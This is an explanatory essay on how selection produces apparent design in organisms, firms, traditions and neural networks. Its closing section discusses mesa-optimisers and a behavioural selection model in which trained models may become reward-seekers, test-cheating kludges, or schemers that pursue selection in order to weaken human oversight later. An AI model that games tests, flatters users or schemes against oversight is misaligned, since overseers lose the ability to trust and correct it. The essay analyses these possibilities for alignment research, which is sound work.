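- A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if there is only enough food for the same number of young as before. The extra young die, and the animals are no better suited to their surroundings.
- Corals may suit the local current because the current shapes them as they grow, without any genetic difference between them.
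- Land snails on windy coasts in the Bahamas have thick, white, squat shells, which they produce by 12 different combinations of growth patterns. Selection may explain the shells, but which combination a population has may depend on where it happened to start.

### The adaptationists' reply

Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that asking what an organ is for had been the basis of every advance in physiology for centuries. The biologist John Maynard Smith had already argued that optimality models can be useful even if nature doesn't optimise, as long as organisms are fairly well adapted. Dennett went further, claiming that the life sciences and medicine would collapse without adaptationist thinking.

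Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, thinks that such arguments mix up three positions:

- *Empirical adaptationism* holds that selection is so powerful, and the supply of variation so unrestricted, that we can largely predict how organisms evolve from selection alone.
- *Methodological adaptationism* recommends looking for good design as the best way to start research, even if the search sometimes fails.
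- *Explanatory adaptationism* holds that the apparent design of organisms is the most important thing for biology to explain, and that selection explains it.

Someone can accept any of these without the others. Richard Dawkins allows that drift causes most genetic change, but he finds evolution boring where it doesn't produce adaptations, so he seems to accept the explanatory claim. George Williams gave selection a large role, but he said not to assume adaptation without clear evidence, which is the opposite of the methodological advice.

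The three positions also need different evidence. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed testing the empirical claim by building models that include only selection, then checking whether adding drift and other factors improves their predictions. Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected that a model without selection might do equally well, so Godfrey-Smith recommends comparing models of similar complexity. The methodological claim can be judged by the method's results. The explanatory claim is partly a judgement about what matters. Motoo Kimura, who developed the theory that most molecular change is neutral, didn't think biologists should rank true explanations by how interesting they are.

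Mayr's point about physiology is therefore a decent defence of the method, but it does nothing to show that Barash was right about bluebirds.

Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism* recently challenged this division. Novick agrees that the positions are logically independent, but argues that the empirical and methodological versions become general claims about evolution only when the explanatory version supports them.

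One example is a population divided into partly isolated groups. Drift carries one group through a stage of lower fitness, selection then improves its design beyond anything the other groups have, and migrants spread the new design through the whole population. A model with only selection correctly predicts which design wins and explains why it beat the others available, but it doesn't explain how any group got through the stage of lower fitness. A biologist can call selection *the* explanation only by treating why the design won as the question that matters. Similarly, looking for adaptations is the best general way to study evolution only if adaptations most need explaining.

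This seems right about the ambitious versions, although it depends on reserving the word "adaptationism" for them, as Novick more or less admits. It still allows the modest claim that selection explains why one variant replaced another, which is all that the history of a particular trait requires. It is also a good reason to state the question exactly, because predation by birds helps explain why black moths became rare but not where they came from.

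### What a selective history has to establish

Brandon's conditions for claiming that flowers are red to attract pollinators also apply to other traits. The trait must have varied heritably, the variants must have differed in reproduction, and there must be evidence that the proposed effect caused that difference. A biologist also has to show that drift is unlikely to have produced the change, given the population's size, and that the trait isn't a by-product of selection for something else.

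Few studies can supply all of this for the distant past, so biologists usually combine methods.

### Counting peppered moths

Peppered moths are normally pale with dark speckles. A black form became common in Britain as industry spread in the nineteenth century, and declined rapidly after 1970 as the air became cleaner. A single gene controls the difference, so it is heritable. The standard explanation is that birds eat the moths they can see, and soot on the bark hid the black ones.

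By the 1990s many biologists doubted the experiments behind this explanation. Researchers had pinned dead moths to tree trunks, where moths supposedly rarely rest, or had released far too many in one place. Michael Majerus designed a larger experiment to address these objections but died in 2009 before publishing the results. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed them in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*.

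Majerus worked in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge. Each night he put single moths into 12 net sleeves around randomly chosen branches, so that they could settle where they liked. He removed the sleeves before dawn and checked four hours after sunrise which moths were still there. Adding up the six years gives these totals:

| | Pale | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 4,522 | 342 |
| Missing | 963 | 100 |
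| Share missing | 21.3% | 29.2% |

A black moth was therefore about 90% as likely as a pale one to survive the morning. Cook and colleagues allow for differences between years and estimate the daily disadvantage at 9.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 15.7%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.003). In 2006 black moths did slightly better, but only 34 were released. Because the moths live for several days, a daily disadvantage of this size is enough to explain why the black form fell from about 12% of the local population in 2001 to about 1% in 2007.

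Majerus also had evidence about the cause. He watched through binoculars as birds of nine species took about 26% of the missing moths. He presumed that predators had eaten the rest, since the moths rarely fly by day. In a separate experiment, bats ate 419 moths without favouring either colour. He also found 135 wild moths at rest, 35% of them on trunks, so the older experiments were less unnatural than critics had claimed.

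Direct measurement like this can identify selection and its cause while both are operating. But Majerus measured selection against black moths in a clean garden, more than a century after they had begun to spread. To explain the spread, we have to assume that the same birds favored black moths on sooty trees. This assumption is safe here because older experiments support it and the black form rose and fell with pollution. A similar assumption would be much less safe for a trait that spread ten million years ago, when its bearers may have had different predators.

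### Timing dung flies

If a trait has spread through a whole species, there may be no variants left to compare. A biologist can still calculate what selection should have produced and check how closely the animals match it.

Geoff Parker studied yellow dung flies, which mate around fresh droppings. Most females arrive carrying sperm from earlier males. The longer a male mates with a female, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for another female.

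Parker describes his method in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*. He irradiated some males so that eggs fertilised by their sperm didn't hatch, and so could work out whose sperm had fertilised which eggs. The last male to mate fertilised over 80% of the eggs on average. From data like these, Parker calculated the mating time that would give a male the most offspring. *Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa*, a review of the field that his work started, gives the predicted best time as 42 minutes.

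A simplified version of the calculation comes close to his result. Let a male who mates for t minutes fertilise a share 1 − e^(−ct) of the eggs, where c is how fast he replaces earlier sperm. If he spends T minutes searching and guarding for each female, his rate of success is:

(1 − e^(−ct)) / (T + t)

Textbook accounts of Parker's work put T at 156 minutes and the average mating in the field at about 36. With c = 0.061 per minute, the formula gives:

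| Minutes mating | Share of eggs fertilised | Full clutches per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 4.00 |
| 36 | 89% | 4.63 |
| 42 | 92% | 4.66 |
| 60 | 97% | 4.51 |

The flies stop about six minutes earlier than predicted, but this lowers their success by less than 1%, because the curve is almost flat near its peak. The prediction is impressive, since the calculation could have given an answer in hours rather than minutes. The six-minute difference may still mean the model leaves something out, such as the resources used to make sperm, because selection can act on differences of even 1% in a large population.

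A biologist who adds such a factor needs to test the new model too. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* (1994) adds a male's sperm reserves, how often he meets females and the time of day. Its model predicts that larger males mate for longer. But Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, report that larger males mate for less time. They transfer sperm faster, so the last male fertilises about 89% of the eggs whatever his size. The simple formula can produce this constant share, but only if large males also spend proportionately less time between females, which a researcher could measure.

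A successful prediction is good evidence about what selection favoured, since a false story is unlikely to give the right number. It gives little evidence of how the behaviour evolved, because different histories can lead to the same optimum. The inference also relies on past conditions having resembled those the researcher measured. If ancestral males had spent twice as long between females, the formula would have given a best time of about 52 minutes.

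### Milk and ancient DNA

Evidence sometimes survives from the period when a trait was spreading. Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people make much less lactase after childhood, but many Europeans have a gene variant that keeps them making it, a trait called *lactase persistence*. The usual explanation is that dairy farming provided milk, people who could digest it were better fed, and the variant spread as people relied more on milk.

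Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested this story in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*. To find out when and where people used milk, they collected results from 6,899 animal fat residues in broken pots from 554 sites. They also used published DNA from more than 1,700 ancient people in Europe and Asia. People in most of Europe used milk widely from the start of farming, when hardly anyone had the variant. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the variant wasn't common until about 2000 BC.

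They then compared two models of its spread. In one, selection was stronger at times and places where people used more milk, and in the other it was the same everywhere. The milk model explained the ancient DNA no better, even though simulations had shown that the test could detect a link with milk use if there was one.

Modern data also count against the usual story. In the UK Biobank, a large health study, 92% of people without the variant mainly drank cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The variant made no meaningful difference to death rates or to how many children people had. So lacking it seems to do healthy adults little harm today, even if they drink milk.

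Evershed and colleagues propose that undigested lactose did much more harm in prehistory. It can cause diarrhoea, which is unpleasant for a healthy person but can kill someone who is starving or already has an infection. They had no direct records of hunger or disease, so they used swings in population size as a sign of famine and the density of settlements as a sign of infection. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection varied with the population swings than if selection was constant, and 284 times more probable if it varied with settlement density.

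One adaptive story has again replaced another, as Gould and Lewontin might complain, but the first failed a test it could have passed, and the second did better on the same data. The variant also rose too quickly and too widely for drift to be a plausible explanation, which is separate evidence that selection of some kind occurred.

The cause is less certain than the large ratios make it seem. Each ratio compares a proposal only with constant selection, and crowded settlements differ from sparse ones in many ways besides disease. A model based on sunlight, which relates to an older idea about vitamin D and calcium, also did better than constant selection, but sunlight varies with latitude, as do many other things. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, still emphasise the calories, protein and growth that milk provides.

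Ancient DNA can show when and how fast a variant spread, which nobody can learn from living moths or flies, but it doesn't show why carriers had more surviving children. The explanation for lactose tolerance may also differ outside Europe. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, reports that one researcher hopes others will investigate places such as the Mongolian steppe, where dairying is widespread but lactose tolerance has never been common.

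## Markets and traditions that work without anyone intending it

A child can inherit a gene for digesting milk, but has to learn from other people how to keep cows and make cheese. People learn slightly different versions of such techniques and copy some versions more than others. Businesses also differ, and those that lose money for long enough close. Selection can therefore act on techniques, rules and firms, and it may leave behind some that work well for reasons nobody knows.

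This is harder to establish for markets than for livers, because people plan. A baker usually wants to make a profit, so a bakery may suit its market because of selection, the baker's own pursuit of money, or both.

### Firms that survive

Economists of the 1930s commonly assumed that a firm maximises its profit by expanding production until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. Robert Hall and Charles Hitch challenged this in 1939, arguing that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production. Their challenge began a long controversy, which Levallois (2008) describes in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*.

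In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists could keep most of their tools without assuming that anyone maximises profit. He thought people couldn't even follow the instruction "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain. Suppose one plan would earn 100 on average but might lose 300, and another would earn 80 on average and never less than 60. A bold owner might choose the first and a cautious one the second, and neither could work out from the instruction which plan is right.

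To survive, a firm only has to take in more than it spends. Whether it does depends on its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are slow.

Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be travelling after a few hours, even though none of the travellers knew where the gasoline was. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, the travellers stranded there will start moving again, and the pattern of traffic will change without any traveller changing course.

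He applies the same reasoning to wages. In an example with invented numbers, half the bakeries in a region work mostly by hand, half use machines, and each bakery sells 1,050 worth of bread a day.

| | Hand bakery | Machine bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 8 | 4 |
| Daily cost of equipment | 150 | 550 |
| Profit at a wage of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Profit at a wage of 120 | −60 | 20 |

After the wage rises, the hand bakeries close, and the average number of workers per bakery falls from six to four. An economist who expected employers to use less labour when wages rise would have predicted this correctly. Yet every owner could have truthfully told a researcher that they never adjusted their workforce.

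Long survival isn't good evidence of skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. Alchian says that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and a dozen after a thousand. The standard formula gives about 80 and 8, but the difference doesn't affect his point. We can't tell whether a company has lasted a hundred years because of good management until we know how many companies started and what risks they took.

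Alchian first assumed that businesses act at random to show how much selection could do by itself, though he didn't think real businesses behave that way. He then added people who copy whatever seems to have worked for others. He thought conventional markups and accounting ratios were imitations of past successes that had become rules. Some people copy badly and discover something better by accident. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

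Some persistence of this kind is necessary, because if the travellers chose a new road at random every hour, those who had just found gasoline would be no more likely than anyone else to find it again.

### Friedman's stronger conclusion

Milton Friedman argued similarly in a 1953 essay on economic method that economists may treat firms *as if* they maximised their returns, whatever actually determines their decisions. He reasoned that a business will prosper and expand if habit or luck leads it to act as a maximiser would, and will otherwise tend to lose resources. He compared treating firms this way to predicting where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get.

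Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, likewise read Alchian as showing that economists can make useful predictions about firms that can't maximise profits, because markets "adopt" the firms that best fit their surroundings. But markets can only select among firms that exist. Suppose shops have tried markups of 5%, 10% and 15%, which earn them 2, 6 and 4 a day. A markup of 12% would earn 7, but no shop has tried it. Selection will make the 10% markup more common, but an economist who assumes that shops maximise profits will predict 12%.

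Alchian insisted that success comes from the actions "actually tried", not from "some set of perfect actions". He also doubted that firms could reach the optimum by trial and error. A short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to go down first. And if conditions keep changing, an owner can't tell whether this year's profit rose because of a new method or because customers had more money.

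Friedman's argument is strongest where competition is intense and many firms try many methods, because a firm that merely breaks even will then lose customers to better ones. Alchian knew this reply and thought it relied on a very implausible assumption about competition. Selection does give economists a reason to expect higher wages to reduce the number of workers per bakery, as in the example. But the prediction requires only that existing firms differ, so it can hold even if neither kind of bakery is the best possible.

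### Markets full of random traders

Even without selection, a market can work well when its traders aren't clever. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a market experiment with programs that made random bids and offers.

The market was a *double auction*, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), Gode and Sunder set up five markets with different supply and demand, and ran each with three kinds of trader: humans, programs that could bid anything, and programs with a budget constraint, which stopped them from buying an item for more than it was worth to them or selling it for less than it cost them.

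Efficiency here means traders' gains from trade as a share of the largest possible gains. Adding the budget constraint was enough to raise the programs' efficiency close to 100%, about the same as people's.

A small example shows how this can happen. Three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers can supply one each at a cost of 2, 5 and 9. The largest possible gain is 11, which the traders get if the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers:

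(10 + 8) − (2 + 5) = 11

If nothing stops traders from making a loss and everybody trades, the total gain is only 6, or 55% of the maximum:

(10 + 8 + 4) − (2 + 5 + 9) = 6

With the constraint, the third buyer can't buy from the third seller, because no price suits both. Some of the possible gain would be lost if the third buyer got the cheapest seller's item, but that buyer would have to outbid the others to get it. If each buyer makes one random bid between zero and their own value, the third buyer's bid is the highest only one time in 15. So under these rules, the items usually go to the buyers who value them most, even though no trader intends this.

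This results from the market's rules, not from selection among traders. Nobody copied the programs that did well or removed those that did badly, and no program changed how it bid. The rules do filter bids, but a rejected bid has no influence on the next one, so improvements can't accumulate as they do in Alchian's economy. The rules themselves may have been selected, if exchanges with poor rules lost business, but we can't learn that from this experiment.

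Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, independently of traders' motives, intelligence or learning. *Importance of Being Intelligent* (Sunder, 2022) still attributes it to the rules and structure of markets. But it is debatable whether the budget constraint, which stops traders from buying or selling at a loss, is part of the market. A person who refuses to pay 12 for something worth 10 to her is using a little intelligence, and the trading programs worked without it only because Gode and Sunder had built in the refusal.

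In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) raised a different objection, about prices. They showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, random traders' average price can be far from the *equilibrium price*, at which supply equals demand, and that probability theory predicts the size of the gap. Many readers had taken the experiment to show that random traders also reach the equilibrium price.

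Suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values the item at 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition between sellers should drive the price down to 50. Programs with a budget constraint can trade at any price from 50 to 100, so their average price will be above 50, but if they keep bidding long enough, every buyer gets an item and the market is perfectly efficient. Cliff and Bruten's criticism therefore does not refute the efficiency result. Their own "zero-intelligence-plus" programs, which adjust their bids through simple learning, produced prices much closer to those of human traders.

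Not everybody accepts their analysis. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites later work that favours Gode and Sunder, including a 2008 paper by Othman that found an error in the basis of the critique. But the flat-supply example doesn't depend on any difficult analysis. Another replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that Gode and Sunder's results depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading procedure. This limits how far we can generalise from their results, though it also supports the view that the rules matter a great deal.

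### A wheel that improved faster than its makers' knowledge

Many traditional tools are so well made that it seems unlikely that anyone worked them out from first principles. Some anthropologists think people kept small improvements, generation after generation, without knowing why they helped. Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested this idea in 2019 with students in Lille, France.

The students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be moved closer to the hub or further out. Weights close to the hub make a wheel easier to spin, while an off-centre arrangement can give it a better start. The students were in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed on the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in the chain. Afterwards, every student took a test that involved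 predicting which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

| | First in the chain | Fifth in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average final speed (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average test score out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The time to cover the metre fell from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved over 70% of the possible improvement, while their test scores stayed flat.

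In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, and the wheels improved at a similar rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they experimented only with the kind of wheel the theory recommended.

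The result is easy to overstate. The students knew that they were supposed to make the wheel faster, the experimenters paid them partly by speed, and they chose each new arrangement with that aim, whereas Alchian's travellers had no idea where the gasoline was. The students apparently lacked a good account of why some wheels were fast, but they didn't move the weights at random. Olivier Morin, a researcher who commented for Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, pointed out that imperfect understanding isn't the same as none.

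François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon doubted the test. In their post *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they explain that the students could also answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Picking at random from all three answers would score 3.3 on average, and tossing a coin between the two wheels would score 5, more than the students scored. In early 2020 Osiurak's group repeated the experiment using a longer test without the "no difference" option, and found that understanding increased along with speed. They concluded that technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical things work, plays an important part in improving technology.

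Every student in the Lille chains could choose the "no difference" answer, so it can't by itself explain why scores didn't rise, though it may have made the test less sensitive. A third experiment supports both sides to some extent. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) tested 90 people in Gothenburg, keeping the ten original pairs of wheels but removing the "no difference" answer. Speeds rose again, while test scores rose only slightly and had no relation to speed. But the written theories improved from the first person to the fourth, and people with better theories built faster wheels.

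Högberg and colleagues think the test measured the wrong thing, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare finished ones. This is plausible, but each person after the first had read a predecessor's theory, so some of the improvement in the theories may have come from copying.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, argues that Osiurak and his co-authors haven't made clear whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning about physical objects. If it is ordinary reasoning, the experiments show only that people in modern Western cultures use their general intelligence when they handle tools, which would surprise nobody. Heyes is equally critical of the other side, which says that people copy but doesn't explain what happens in the mind when they do. The wheel experiments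 show that people can improve a device while holding a partial or mistaken theory of it, but not that they could do so without reasoning at all.

### Elster's missing link

A good arrangement of the wheel lasted because one student recorded it and the next used it. Explanations of social institutions often leave out how a beneficial practice lasted. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* describes a principle, which it attributes to the sociologist Robert Merton, that beneficial consequences can explain a social practice even if nobody intended or recognised them.

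The political theorist Jon Elster thought it was far too easy to explain an institution by its benefits. Nearly every institution benefits somebody, and the benefit may be incidental, as when Filan's liver benefits his bank. Elster accepts a benefit as an explanation only if the institution produces it for some group and people neither intend it nor recognise how it comes about. The benefit must also help keep the institution going, through a feedback loop that includes the group. Anyone who offers such an explanation has to say what the loop is.

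Alchian's account of conventional markups seems to meet this requirement. Suppose some shops add 10% to their costs and others add 30%. In a bad year the shops that add 10% can't pay their debts, and many close. New owners copy the markup of the shops that are still open, so 30% becomes the custom of the trade. The owners want to make money, but they needn't realise that this markup gets them through bad years. A historian could check each step against records of closures and prices, and might find that it didn't happen.

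Elster uses Marx's theory of history as an example of a failed explanation. On a common reading of the theory, a society has its economic relations because they help its productive forces grow. According to a review of Elster in The New York Review of Books, he objects that this makes no sense as an explanation until someone says exactly how people's economic and political choices bring it about, and that Marx never does.

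The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx by arguing that we can have evidence that an institution exists because it is useful before we know the mechanism. If a type of institution regularly appears when it would be useful, its usefulness probably helps explain why it appears. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably have thought the same about animals. Cohen is right that this pattern is evidence, but something else might produce both the institution and the conditions that make it useful, and this is hard to rule out without a mechanism. Greenish livers, for example, also appeared regularly where clearing poison was useful, even though their color did not help clear it.

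Elster also objected to explanations that change their time scale when the facts don't fit. If a government does something that harms capitalists, a functionalist can still say that it serves their interests in the long run. An official might plan that far ahead, but then the benefit is intended. Selection can't favor something harmful now because it will bring a gain later, so it can't provide the missing mechanism either.

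### Inferring malice and scrapping traditions

The LessWrong post *Optimisation* distinguishes planning by forecasts (*predictive* optimisation) from selection by past results (*selective* optimisation) and draws practical lessons from the difference. It warns that people tend to mistake selection for planning because they are inclined to see intentions everywhere.

One such mistake is to infer malice from harm. The post gives the example of political extremists who say "the system" is designed to stop people from ever having a house or finding love. It suggests they are often right that things are suspiciously well arranged against them, but overestimate how much anybody planned it. They may then look for a group that could decide to stop it, when no such group exists.

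Some gyms make it hard to cancel a membership. Perhaps a manager designed the cancellation form to trap people. Or perhaps gyms used various forms, the gyms with the most awkward ones lost fewer members, and other gyms copied the successful gyms' procedures. Customers face the same form in either case, but the remedies differ. Replacing the manager helps if the manager designed the form to trap people, but if the form was copied, a new manager will probably inherit it, and it would be better to change the rules so that awkward forms are no longer profitable.

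The innocent explanation also needs evidence. Internal emails might show that the manager knew what the form was for. Even if nobody designed it, a manager who learns what it does and keeps it is then using it on purpose.

The other mistake is to scrap a tradition because nobody can say what it is for. "Chesterton's fence" is the principle that you shouldn't remove a fence until you know why somebody put it there. The post's version also covers practices that nobody planned, and recommends at least roughly estimating how much optimisation has gone into a practice before abandoning it.

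Cooks in Mexico and Central America have long soaked maize in water with lime or wood ash. When maize spread to Europe, the soaking mostly didn't spread with it. People who ate little besides maize developed pellagra, a sometimes fatal disease caused by a lack of niacin. Maize contains niacin, but the body can hardly use it until soaking releases it, which nobody could have explained before the twentieth century.

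Cooks may have kept soaking maize because it loosens the hulls and makes a better dough, which any cook can see. The niacin that prevents pellagra might be a side effect. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to give up soaking, since the family will get ill without it, whatever the reason cooks kept doing it.

How a tradition arose affects how far to trust it. A custom's age is good evidence of a hidden benefit only if people tried alternatives and those who chose badly fared worse or had fewer imitators. Even then, the benefit may have gone to whoever enforced the custom, or the conditions that made it useful may no longer hold. A village that wants to drop a laborious step in preparing its food could let a few households try first, but the trial should last months because a vitamin deficiency takes that long to appear.

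## Neural networks shaped by training

Like the cooks who soaked maize, people who train neural networks can often see that something works without knowing what each part contributes. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its *weights*, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets them. Filan worried about controllers made this way. The programmer in his example keeps whatever scores well, without finding out whether it works like a liver or like a hungry fox.

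The usual training procedure is gradient descent. The network produces some output and a formula measures its error. For each weight, calculus then gives a slope, which is how fast the error would change if that weight increased. Every weight moves a small step against its slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the slope is 3 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.03. Training repeats this update many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning there is no correct output to compare with, so the network tries actions, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the better-rewarded actions more likely.

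### Is gradient descent selection?

The post *Optimisation* lists gradient descent as a selective process. A commenter objected that natural selection needs a varied population, some of which dies out, while gradient descent has no pool of competing candidates. Another commenter replied that both processes make local changes with little or no foresight. On this view, all the possible small steps compete at each update, and the steepest one wins.

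Some mathematical results support the reply. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied training that changes a network's weights at random and keeps or rejects each change according to its result. They proved that, as the changes become very small, this training becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. Similarly, a walker in fog could take short steps in random directions and step back whenever one led uphill. Her sideways movements would cancel out over time, so on average she would go straight downhill, as she would if she could calculate the slope.

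*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) extends the link between evolution and stochastic gradient descent to a class of algorithms based on a model from population genetics. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites Fisher's theorem and Price's equation as evidence that the mathematics of evolution was never inherently gradient-free.

But these equivalences hold in a limit, and the commenter who objected pointed to work in which an evolutionary method trained a language model to behave differently from one trained by gradient descent. There is also a difference in what the two processes achieve. Natural selection can steadily lower mean fitness, as in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas gradient descent on fixed examples has a single error to reduce, and reduces it if the steps are small enough. So gradient descent has a better claim than natural selection to be an optimiser. (Reinforcement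 learning is less tidy, because the network's own behaviour affects which situations it meets.)

Gradient descent calculates which nearby variant would do better instead of keeping or discarding variants that exist, so strictly it isn't a selecting process in the sense used here. This difference matters less for explaining a network's features. Training moved a weight to its present value because the moves reduced the error, which is close to saying that the weight has a selected effect. A weight usually influences many behaviours, so an update that improves one can also alter others that the training never scores, much as the faster livers were also green.

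### An optimiser that makes an optimiser

In 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* introduced names for the two things that Filan's programmer might confuse. The training procedure is the *base optimiser*, and it improves the network according to a *base objective* written by programmers, such as reward. If the trained network itself searches for outputs that score well by some standard, it is a *mesa-optimiser*, and that standard, which nobody writes, is its *mesa-objective*.

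Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both lead to the same behavior in training, but in a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the agent would go to the door if it had learned to seek doors and to the chair if it had learned to seek red things.

Hubinger and colleagues also considered when training would produce a mesa-optimiser at all. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network has no need to search. They expected search to pay when situations vary a lot, and offered a toy model of why. Let P be the total effort that training can spend, N the number of situations that each need a different policy, x the effort that the network itself spends searching in each situation, and f(x) the cost to training of building a network that can search that much.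 Training will favour the x that maximises:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

With P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x², chosen here for illustration, the best amount of search is N/20:

| Situations (N) | Best search effort (x) | Total effort per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Search adds almost nothing to the total when there are ten situations but doubles it when there are 200, because training is divided among all the situations, while the network's search can be applied entirely to the current one.

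They thought several other conditions would favour a mesa-optimiser. If training is biased towards short programs, a general route-finder may be shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. Memory helps, since a search has to store what it has tried. Training must also be able to reach the search through small changes that each improve the score, a restriction that also applies to natural selection. A penalty on running time should make search less likely.

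These were hypotheses. Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory because they doubted that 2019 systems would show the effect unless someone arranged it. The best-studied case since then is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level impossible. It was trained with reinforcement learning, and nobody built a planner into it.

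Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could read the network's planned box movements from its internal activity, up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited that activity, the network usually moved the box differently, and when they stopped interfering with a bad plan, it usually formed a better one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan in 59 of the network's 96 channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They also found how the network extends a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and how it drops routes that hit a wall.

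The network may not be a mesa-optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a search guided by an explicit objective. The earlier study found no sign that the network compares several complete plans and picks the one with the highest value, though this result was reported with low confidence. In the terms used here, the network does pursue getting boxes onto targets, since it changes its route when a different one would get them there.

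### Turner's argument about reward

Even if a network pursues something, it need not pursue reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is better understood as a cause of changes to the network than as a description of what it pursues. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If nothing in the robot's processing was about the button, the press doesn't create a desire for more presses.

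Training selects agents for getting high reward, but Turner argues that being selected for something doesn't imply pursuing it. He says that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor, and that natural selection favoured fitness without producing creatures that want fitness.

That refutes the general inference, but a particular network could still have reward as its goal. Turner later limited the essay's claim to learning algorithms that adjust behaviour directly without building a model of the world. Gwern disagreed about how widely it applies and, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

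Turner has since dropped one of his arguments. He had reasoned that an agent develops other goals before it can know about reward, as children come to love their friends before they learn anything about the brain. But a language model learns about reward and reinforcement learning from text before its own reinforcement learning begins, so reward-seeking reasoning may already be present for that training to strengthen. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

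### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to reason about which motivations training will leave in a model. Their *behavioural selection model* starts from *cognitive patterns*, meaning anything inside a network that influences its actions, from a narrow habit to a long-term goal. For a model that learns to write code by passing tests, it works like this:

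1. Various patterns influence the code that the model writes.
2. The code passes or fails the tests, and an automatic grader gives it a score.
3. Training strengthens the patterns behind high-scoring code and weakens the others.
4. When training ends, the patterns that did most to get themselves strengthened have the most influence on what the released model does.

To predict a model's motivations, we should therefore ask which patterns cause the behaviour that gets them selected. The trouble is that very different patterns do this equally well:

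| Pattern | Why it produces code that passes | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It aims at reward, or at being selected | Look for new ways to score well |
| Schemer | Being selected gives it power to use later for another goal | Weaken human oversight |
| Kludge | It aims at a mixture of things that used to bring reward, such as passing tests and flattering users | Keep doing those things |

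All three would cheat on a badly written test if cheating scored best. Suppose an observer initially gives them probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%. If all three were equally likely to produce the training record, Bayes' theorem multiplies each probability by the same factor and leaves the percentages unchanged, whether the record covers ten tasks or ten million.

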